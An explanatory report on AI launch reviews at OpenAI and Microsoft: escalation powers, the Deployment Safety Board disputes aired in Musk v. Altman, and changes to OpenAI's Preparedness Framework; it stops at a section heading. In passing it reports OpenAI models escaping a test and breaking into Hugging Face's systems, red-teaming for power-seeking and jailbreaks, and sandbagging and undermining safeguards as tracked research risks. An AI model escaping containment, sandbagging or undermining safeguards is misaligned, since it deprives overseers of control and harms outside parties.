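# What Counts as a Safety Issue When AI Companies Decide to Launch a Model

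## How a launch review works and who can stop a release

Companies that build large AI models put each new one through a launch review, which is the set of checks and approvals that a model or feature goes through before people outside the development team can use it. Testers probe the model, specialists write down the risks they find, and somebody with authority approves, postpones or refuses the release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held a model back over fears of misuse as early as 2019. Since then, OpenAI and its rivals have turned such decisions into standing procedures, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of these procedures.

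Almost everyone in these reviews would call it a safety problem if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They agree much less about a model that imitates a living artist, gives worse answers to people with foreign names, or flatters a lonely user. Some companies treat these problems as safety issues, and others leave them to lawyers or product teams. Whether a company calls a problem a safety issue can determine who hears about it before launch and whether they can do anything about it.

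### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages that a model goes through. During research, staff train and test the model in a sealed-off computing environment. In internal deployment, employees use it for their own work. In external deployment, customers and the public get it. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment is already a large step, since a model in employees' hands can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

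OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, begins the review with a set of automated tests for every model in scope. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards or a halt. To get the most out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. They still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since somebody may later find a way to get more out of it.

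Besides running automated tests, companies use red teaming, which means paying people to try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. They looked for discriminatory answers, help with pathogens, false statements that could feed misinformation, and signs that the model could plan to gain power. OpenAI then used human ratings of the model's replies to train out many of the bad answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose assessors now work on site. They examine the safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, as well as their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

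Staff then write up the results. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. For a model over a threshold, staff add a Safeguards Report setting out each route to severe harm, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also commits the company to recording why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The public sees part of this at launch in a document called a system card. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set the company the higher aim of producing safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on. The paper called them an aspiration and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI.

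The last step is sign-off. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The company largely judges for itself how much remaining risk is too much. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to weigh the consequences of failure in "go/no-go" decisions, but as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, it does not tell them what consequences are too severe.

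In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The procedure OpenAI described in November still gave the SAG a role.

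### The ladder of escalation powers

Escalation power is the authority to refer a launch decision to a higher body, or to attach conditions to the launch, delay it or stop it. Some people have much more of this power than others.

The reviewers with the least power can only advise. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous new abilities, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", but it had no vote on the release, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is more senior, but its role is also largely advisory. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", and the company's leadership appoints its members and chair, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it.

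After reading a Capabilities Report, the SAG may recommend a "deep dive", which can mean commissioning outside evaluators or running a laboratory study to see how much the model actually helps with biological work. It may also ask for further tests of the safeguards. These requests give the SAG more influence because they can briefly delay a launch while the evidence is gathered, although the leadership is free not to wait.

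A release can also come with conditions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the top level of hacking ability in its framework. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that a wider programme for defenders would follow. Everyone else got Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity work.

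Astra had already contributed to a delay. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company's reasons were early evidence of how well Astra could hack and a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

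The highest level of authority is the power to veto or reverse a launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive can refuse a release, and the board can overturn that decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions on its behalf. In an October 2025 overview, OpenAI listed this committee under internal governance, along with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft. OpenAI recently reversed an internal deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed when employees used it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Withdrawing a product from paying customers would presumably have been harder.

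Staff on call may have more direct power to stop a training run than the SAG has to stop a launch. Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so doubt is enough to stop the run. Before a launch, doubt can lead to extra safeguards, but the chief executive still decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI has applied such safeguards to some models because it could not rule out that they were over a threshold. More recently it has promised to slow or stop any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but the value of that promise depends on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

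### The harms that compete for the word "safety"

GPT-4's red-teamers looked for bias, misinformation and help with pathogens in a single exercise. Such harms are handled separately later, when someone has to decide what a finding means for the launch. Five kinds of harm recur in the public disputes.

| Family | What it covers | Who usually handles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death or very large economic damage | Safety team, often a specialist group within it |
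| Misuse | A person deliberately uses the model to do harm, from fraud to weapons | Policy staff write the rules of use; safety and security staff enforce them |
| Bias and unfair treatment | Worse or degrading results for some groups of people | Policy or "responsible AI" staff, together with the product team |
| Copyright and likeness | Copies of protected works, or of a real person's face or voice | Legal department |
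| Model behaviour | Flattery, false statements, tone and emotional influence on ordinary users | Product team and the researchers who train the model |

The last column is a rough guide, since companies divide the work differently and reorganise often. OpenAI does not assign bias or copyright to a named department in either of its two frameworks. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, describes a risk assessment that runs through training, product development and policy, so several departments may well see the same problem.

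The families also overlap. A terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen is a case of both misuse and catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophe also varies between documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

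OpenAI has also described safety in much wider terms. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, defined safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". It sorted failures into misuse by humans, which included political bias and censorship; misaligned AI, which included undue influence on people; and disruption of society, which included growing inequality. It did not mention copyright. Weeks later the company issued the current Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold of thousands of casualties. The two texts are compatible, since a company can define safety broadly and still keep a short list of things that hold back a release.

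### Why the label matters

Suppose a tester finds, ten days before a launch, that a model gives worse advice about loans to people whose names suggest they are immigrants. If the company treats this as a safety issue, the finding may go into the risk report and from there to a committee, the chief executive and perhaps the board. If the company treats it as a product quality issue, it goes to managers who have a launch date to meet and may reasonably decide to fix it in the next update. If it is treated as a legal issue, lawyers assess how likely a lawsuit is and what it would cost. Only the safety route leads to people whose job is to decide whether to release the model at all.

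At OpenAI, the loan problem would not fit the Preparedness Framework because the harm is too small and too spread out. This would keep it off the SAG's agenda and also limit how employees could object. For models under the framework, OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. An employee worried about loans could complain by other means, but could not cite a framework rule that the launch would break.

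A company can test for a harm without letting the result stop a release. People in the field call a test result or concern launch-blocking if it is enough to hold back a release until someone resolves it. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though its own system card recorded that the finished model would agree to write a program rating attractiveness by gender and race. For Astra, OpenAI reported on how the model treats users under 18 and how it handles requests to help with fraud, but the only evaluation it described as "blocking" was a test of alignment before internal use.

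There are good reasons to keep the list short. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. A committee that has to clear every complaint about tone or fairness will have less time for pathogens, and if it stops launches every month, executives will look for ways around it. People who want a wider scope can argue that harms to ordinary users are already happening, while much of the catastrophic list is still a forecast. If a company moves those harms out of safety review, the department that takes them over may not have the power to stop a launch. Whether the list should be short therefore depends partly on what other departments can do. A general counsel who says that a launch would break the law is hard to overrule, probably harder than the SAG, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Treating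 a harm as a legal issue is a weak safeguard mainly where the law is unclear or a fine would cost less than a delay.

### GPT-2 and the argument over caution

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs but was weak by later standards. It withheld the full model and the source code, citing the danger of malicious use, and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter asking for the model. OpenAI released it in stages and published the full version that November.

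In 2025 OpenAI and one of its former employees disagreed about how to interpret the GPT-2 release. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as the company said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it, and correcting the next one. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release, objected that this account of it was wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which is iterative deployment, and that none of the caution had rested on a belief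 in sudden jumps. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read OpenAI's post as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone could produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

On the sequence of events Brundage has the better of it, since a staged release is hard to describe as the opposite of a gradual one. Whether the fears were in proportion is a separate matter. The full model went out within the year and no known disaster followed, which counts against the worst predictions. It counts for little against the staging, which cost nine months and which OpenAI could end as the fears faded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. (His quotation of the GPT-2 passage has "disproportionate" where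 OpenAI's page has "outsized", so the company may have softened it.)

Some evidence supports iterative deployment. After two years of giving people access to GPT-3 and its successors, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which it could hardly have learned without releasing the models. But OpenAI ran those models on its own servers and could cut a customer off. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, as they could with GPT-2, so delaying release is the strongest control over such models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from releases works best when each system differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's would.

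The same four questions apply to each of the later cases: what harm was feared, who could raise it, who could stop the launch, and on what evidence. With GPT-2, the feared harm was misuse. OpenAI's staff raised it, and only OpenAI could withhold the model. The evidence was a forecast of how people might use fluent machine-written text, and the company had no capability threshold to test it against.

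## Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2021 to 2023

No other company had a say when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Microsoft became OpenAI's partner that year and gained a say as it began to supply the supercomputers for OpenAI's models and build products on them. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review the most capable models before release.

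Most of what outsiders know about how the DSB worked in practice comes from people who thought someone had bypassed it. Several of them gave evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and his lawyers used the safety reviews to support that case at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, but they were answering questions from lawyers who wanted to make the lapses seem more or less serious, depending on which side they represented.

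### What sent a model to the board

The fullest public description of the DSB is in a statement that Microsoft (2023) prepared in October for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that reached one before its first release or any "downstream deployment", which means use in a product built on the model. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The board's review included "capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add protections such as content filters and test whether they worked. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

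Microsoft described the board's purpose as "AI safety and alignment", a phrase that leaves the scope open. Many researchers would take it to mean dangerous abilities and models that escape their developers' control. But the staff who prepared the files worked partly from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a company rulebook that also covers fairness, privacy and inclusiveness, so a finding about bias could have reached the board. It is unclear whether such a finding could have delayed a release. Microsoft did not explain what would count as a failed review or who sat on the board.

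A capability threshold is a sensible trigger for review because it directs a small group of reviewers to the models most likely to bring something new. But somebody has to judge that a model has reached the threshold before the board sees it, even though finding out what the model can do is part of the board's job. That person can decide the matter without appearing to overrule a safety reviewer.

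### The risks OpenAI examined in GPT-4

GPT-4 was the largest launch to go through the DSB in these years. After a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators asked for a list of the dangerous-capability tests OpenAI ran on its models. Altman (2023) replied by pointing to the GPT-4 system card, which the company had published in March. The card's safety section covered twelve subjects.

| Subject in the system card | Examples of the concern |
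| --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Confident statements that are false or make no sense |
| Harmful content | Advice on self-harm, hateful material, help in planning violence |
| Representation, allocation and quality of service | Stereotypes, and worse results for some groups of people |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Persuasive false articles and posts |
| Weapons | Help with nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or conventional arms |
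| Privacy | Piecing together information about a private person |
| Cybersecurity | Phishing messages, help in finding flaws in software |
| Risky emergent behaviour | Long-term planning, gaining power or resources |
| Interactions with other systems | Dangerous results when the model uses outside tools |
| Economic impact | Lost jobs and changes in how people work |
| Acceleration | A race between developers that lowers safety standards |
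| Overreliance | Users who trust the model too much or lose skills of their own |

This very broad idea of safety includes bias, privacy and job losses as well as nerve agents, though no launch review could do much about job losses. Copyright has no entry of its own.

A risk could be on the list without blocking the launch. For the entry on acceleration, OpenAI had asked forecasters how the way it launched the model might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce competitive pressure. OpenAI included this forecast in the documents it published with the model.

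Nathan, a podcast host and entrepreneur, was an outside tester with early access to GPT-4 from August 2022. He described the experience soon after the events of November 2023 (*Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*). He spent two months on the model as part of a testing group of about 30 people, and he thought half of them were really engaged. The first version would help with anything. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Nathan asked whether OpenAI had set any preconditions for release, and staff would not tell him.

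The tester took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI then removed him from the testing group for talking to outsiders. This is one man's account, though he supported the release of GPT-4, thought its benefits far outweighed its harms, and worried mainly about the next model. His story suggests that a tester could report a serious failure without knowing what standard OpenAI would apply to it, and that a director with the power to dismiss the chief executive might know less about the model than the tester did.

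### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released and the safety board had not yet approved, according to a letter to Altman from US Congress members Warren and Trahan. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened, but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee made the matter public and journalists followed up.

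OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor, after a board meeting that lasted several hours without Altman bringing it up.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the episode for Musk's side. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), she told the court that the model posed no huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

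She argues that a company that skips the review when little is at stake will find it easier to skip when a lot is, and that by then nobody can be sure the reviewers would spot the difference. A defender of Microsoft could answer that a limited trial is itself a safety measure. In its own statement, Microsoft listed an "incremental release strategy" among the protections for its Bing chatbot, because problems can come to light while few people are using a product. That would be a fair reason for the board to approve a trial in India, but it does not explain why Microsoft went ahead before the board had reviewed it.

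Much depends on whether a trial counts as a release. Under the rule Microsoft described in October 2023, a version of Bing running on GPT-4 seems clearly to be a downstream deployment, and its users were members of the public. But Microsoft wrote that description a year after the trial, and the rule applied in 2022 may have been looser. The statement's claim that GPT-4 went through the board could be true even if the review came after Indian users had started using the model.

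The DSB could not have stopped the India test because it did not learn of it in time. OpenAI may not have been able to stop it either. Altman said in court that Microsoft's commercial rights depended on OpenAI's, so if OpenAI found "a safety reason not to commercialize" some piece of research, Microsoft would not get it (KTVU's *Live updates*). But in India, Microsoft already had the model and controlled the search engine, so it could launch alone, which made the joint board of little use.

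### Toner's request for proof

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors discussed three additions to GPT-4 that some people at the company considered contentious. According to Hagey, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, asked for proof and found that the joint safety board had approved only one.

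Hagey's account leaves unclear whether the safety board had rejected the other two or was still due to consider them. The difference matters because a chief executive with a crowded launch schedule could, in good faith, confuse "approved" with "about to be approved". Altman's general defence at the trial was that he and the directors had misunderstood each other. That would fit this episode, but it fits less well with the India test, about which he apparently said nothing.

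Toner did not think highly of the safety board's methods. In a deposition played to the jury, she called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", said there was no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe, and described the board's work as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). So an approval from the DSB in 2022 may not have been strong evidence that a feature was safe. But it was the only check the directors could point to, and they relied on the chief executive to tell them whether it had happened. Toner could catch the error because she asked for documents, which nobody was obliged to send her.

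### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The India test and a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo are separate cases that press accounts sometimes conflate. GPT-4 Turbo is a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in preview in November 2023. The cases are about a year apart and have little in common beyond the safety board. In India, Microsoft gave users access to a model without approval. The GPT-4 Turbo complaint is about something Altman said inside OpenAI, and that model may well have gone through its review.

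The main witness is Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition played to the court on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and his account differed from Altman's, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

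Peters did not name the model. The report *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying* credits The New Yorker with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo. One of OpenAI's own lawyers also used that name when she questioned another witness about the same episode, which gives the identification better support.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different account. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Molo put this account to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion relied on facts that Molo had asked him to assume, and he had no knowledge of his own about the model.

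Murati's version deserves more weight. She was recalling what she had done herself in the job, and she had no obvious motive to make Altman's conduct look less serious. Molo was arguing a case, and KTVU reported that the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. The accounts could be partly reconciled if OpenAI made the preview available before the review, since Murati did not date the review in the testimony Peters reported, but nothing in the court reports shows that this happened.

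A third witness, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board in 2023, when he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo against Altman. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In a deposition in October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said that he had thought he knew, but only secondhand. On this point, the memo and Murati's testimony are therefore close to being a single source.

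Even if Altman had been right about the legal department, lawyers would be a strange choice to decide whether a model needs a safety review. They can judge whether the companies' agreement requires a review of a particular model, but they are not well placed to know whether the model can do something new and dangerous, which the review is meant to determine.

Some exemptions can be reasonable. The safety board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a panel that has to review every cheaper or faster version from scratch will either delay many harmless updates or stop reading carefully. But exempting a version for these reasons means assuming that it has no important abilities the old one lacked. If the launch team can make that assumption itself, it has done part of the board's job. A safer rule would leave the decision with the reviewers, who could clear a minor update quickly and record why. Microsoft's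 description of the DSB includes no procedure for exemptions. When Murati heard two conflicting accounts of what the lawyers thought, she sent the model to the board anyway, which worked because she was senior enough to insist.

### ChatGPT, copyright and Toner's paper

ChatGPT, the most consequential OpenAI launch of the period, may not have needed a capability review. It came out on 30 November 2022 and ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI's customers were already using. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal). Another director at the time, Shivon Zilis, said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of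 Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

A threshold for a model's abilities would not catch a launch like that, because the underlying model was familiar. The launch let anybody talk to it for free, and within two months more than 100 million people had signed up.

Toner discussed the consequences in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and published in October 2023, while she was still on OpenAI's board. The paper examined how governments and companies can make promises believable, chiefly by doing things that would leave them worse off if the promise were false. *Decoding Intentions* treated the GPT-4 system card as a sincere attempt at this, but argued that the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it because competitors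 cut short their safety and ethics reviews to rush out their own chatbots. It compared this release unfavourably with the behaviour of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until others had released something similar.

The paper also noted that OpenAI had been criticized over the safety and ethics of the ChatGPT and GPT-4 launches. It listed copyright among the problems, along with the working conditions of the people who label training data and the ease with which users bypassed the models' safeguards. Intellectual property was not among the twelve subjects of the system card, but it entered the board's dispute over safety when a director included it in this list of safety and ethics problems.

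The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded Toner over the paper and told colleagues in an email that it was damaging, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. He wrote that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Sutskever later testified that he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board.

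Altman's reported objection was about harm to the company, not whether copyright belongs under safety, and he had some reason to worry. Newspaper publishers who sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles later cited the clash in their complaint as a sign that the companies had known about the copyright problem. A director who describes a legal risk as a safety issue in print may give the other side's lawyers something to quote, so a company has a motive to keep such matters with its own lawyers, whether or not they belong there.

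### The dismissal and the verdict

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati became interim chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that within days nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and rejecting the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Altman was back by 22 November. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, as did Sutskever, who had changed sides and signed the letter.

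The directors did not accuse Altman of releasing an unsafe model. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune (2026)). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. For these two, candour and safety were hard to separate, because a part-time board with no laboratory of its own depends on the chief executive to tell it which models have passed review.

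Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and gave the conflicting accounts of the lawyers' view as an example of how he made her job harder. She also wanted him to stay as chief executive, and said that the directors had followed a process nobody could trust. Even if her criticism was about management, what she described can also be seen as a safety problem, because she says he misled her about whether a model needed a safety review. But Murati, who knew the episode best, did not regard it as grounds for removing him, which is evidence against the more dramatic accounts of it. She now runs a competitor of OpenAI.

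Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and attributed the break to misunderstandings, a loss of trust and "a big difference of opinion". When Molo asked about the former colleagues who had accused him of lying, including about safety processes, he disputed how Molo characterised their evidence. The answers KTVU reported from his day on the stand were general, and none dealt with Kwon or the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's lawyers focused on the quality of the evidence, and got Sutskever to concede how much of his memo was second-hand. They also called Zico Kolter, a director since August 2024, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

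Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a requirement would have given someone like Toner a formal right to the documents she had to ask for. But it would not have alerted anyone to the India test sooner, because a committee can examine only the launches it hears about.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine-member jury found that Musk had missed the time limits of two to three years for filing his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury made a finding on whether OpenAI or Microsoft had bypassed the safety board, or on what Altman had told Murati. Musk said he would appeal.

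## Which risks OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, set out the company's own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, less than four weeks after Altman's return. It included a list of the risks that counted, a scale for each, and a score above which OpenAI would not release a model. Microsoft's description of the Deployment Safety Board two months earlier had included none of these. OpenAI has since rewritten the list once and promised to revise the framework again. A harm removed from the list no longer has a route to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the changes show which harms OpenAI was prepared, at least on paper, to hold a launch for.

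### Four categories and a pass mark

The 2023 framework had four tracked categories, the types of risk that OpenAI undertook to measure and guard against before release: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without human help. OpenAI called them the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. By catastrophe it meant hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Bias was never on this list because OpenAI dealt with it, along with hallucination, in other parts of its safety work.

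Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For persuasion, OpenAI rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could supply at almost no cost. A model rated low was about as convincing as a poor article, and one rated medium matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A model rated high had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone like the leader of a mass movement. A model rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

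Testers had to score each model twice, first without protections, using versions trained for the misuse in question, and then with protections in place. OpenAI would release a model only if the second score was medium or lower in every category, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Restricting the model to trusted customers could count as a protection.

A rule like this reduces discretion in launch decisions, because an executive who dislikes the outcome has to dispute the score. But OpenAI wrote the scale and did the scoring, and it admitted that its definitions of medium, high and critical were speculative.

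OpenAI illustrated the procedure with an imaginary model that scores high on persuasion. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, includes the score in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) accepts the evidence, which stops the release, and the SAG and the team agree on a set of protections. The chief executive approves the plan, and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI releases the model only after new tests show that its score has fallen to medium and, if a qualified outside auditor is available, the auditor confirms the result.

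Under the 2023 rules, the board would receive the paperwork without asking, whereas in 2022 Toner had to ask for proof of the joint safety board's approvals. OpenAI left that promise out of the next version, which lets a board committee see the process and demand reports.

### Five criteria for the list

OpenAI replaced these rules on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The 2023 list had come without a formal test for what belonged on it. Now a risk had to meet five criteria, all of them, to become a tracked category:

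1. Plausible: it is possible to trace a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, the same people could not cause the same harm on that scale or at that cost.
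5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

The severity threshold barely changed, with "many individuals" becoming thousands and the sum of money staying the same. The other four criteria narrowed the list more, because a risk must meet all five to be tracked.

OpenAI kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons as tracked categories, and split up model autonomy. The ability to speed up AI research became its own tracked category, called AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved the ability to survive and replicate without human help to a new list of "research categories", along with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. It also added two new entries to that list, sandbagging (when a model underperforms in safety tests) and undermining safeguards.

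OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, though it did not suggest that they were less deadly. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and classified expertise, and OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. A risk can therefore lose its tracked status partly because the company cannot measure it.

For a research category, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen and developing tests for it, and the SAG receives the results. A finding in a research category does not normally delay a launch by itself, but it can add to what a launch requires. For example, a model that has reached a threshold in cybersecurity may need a separate report on what would stop it from acting harmfully on its own.

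OpenAI also changed its rule for release. It dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its operations. A model now counted as High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open an unprecedented new route. OpenAI could release a model at either level once the model had safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needed such safeguards during development.

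In 2023, a model had to score no higher than medium risk when tested with its safeguards in place. OpenAI later called repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model a flawed approach and promised to examine each safeguard instead. The objection was reasonable, since a model that refuses every request in a test may still comply with a determined attacker a week later. But a critic inside the company can more easily point to a score that is too high than show that a safeguard is insufficient.

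The new text closed a gap that the GPT-4 Turbo dispute had exposed. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG now decides, rather than the company's lawyers. Lighter versions of existing models ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have grown significantly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was glad of the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those adapted through extra training). The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful models.

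### If a rival releases first

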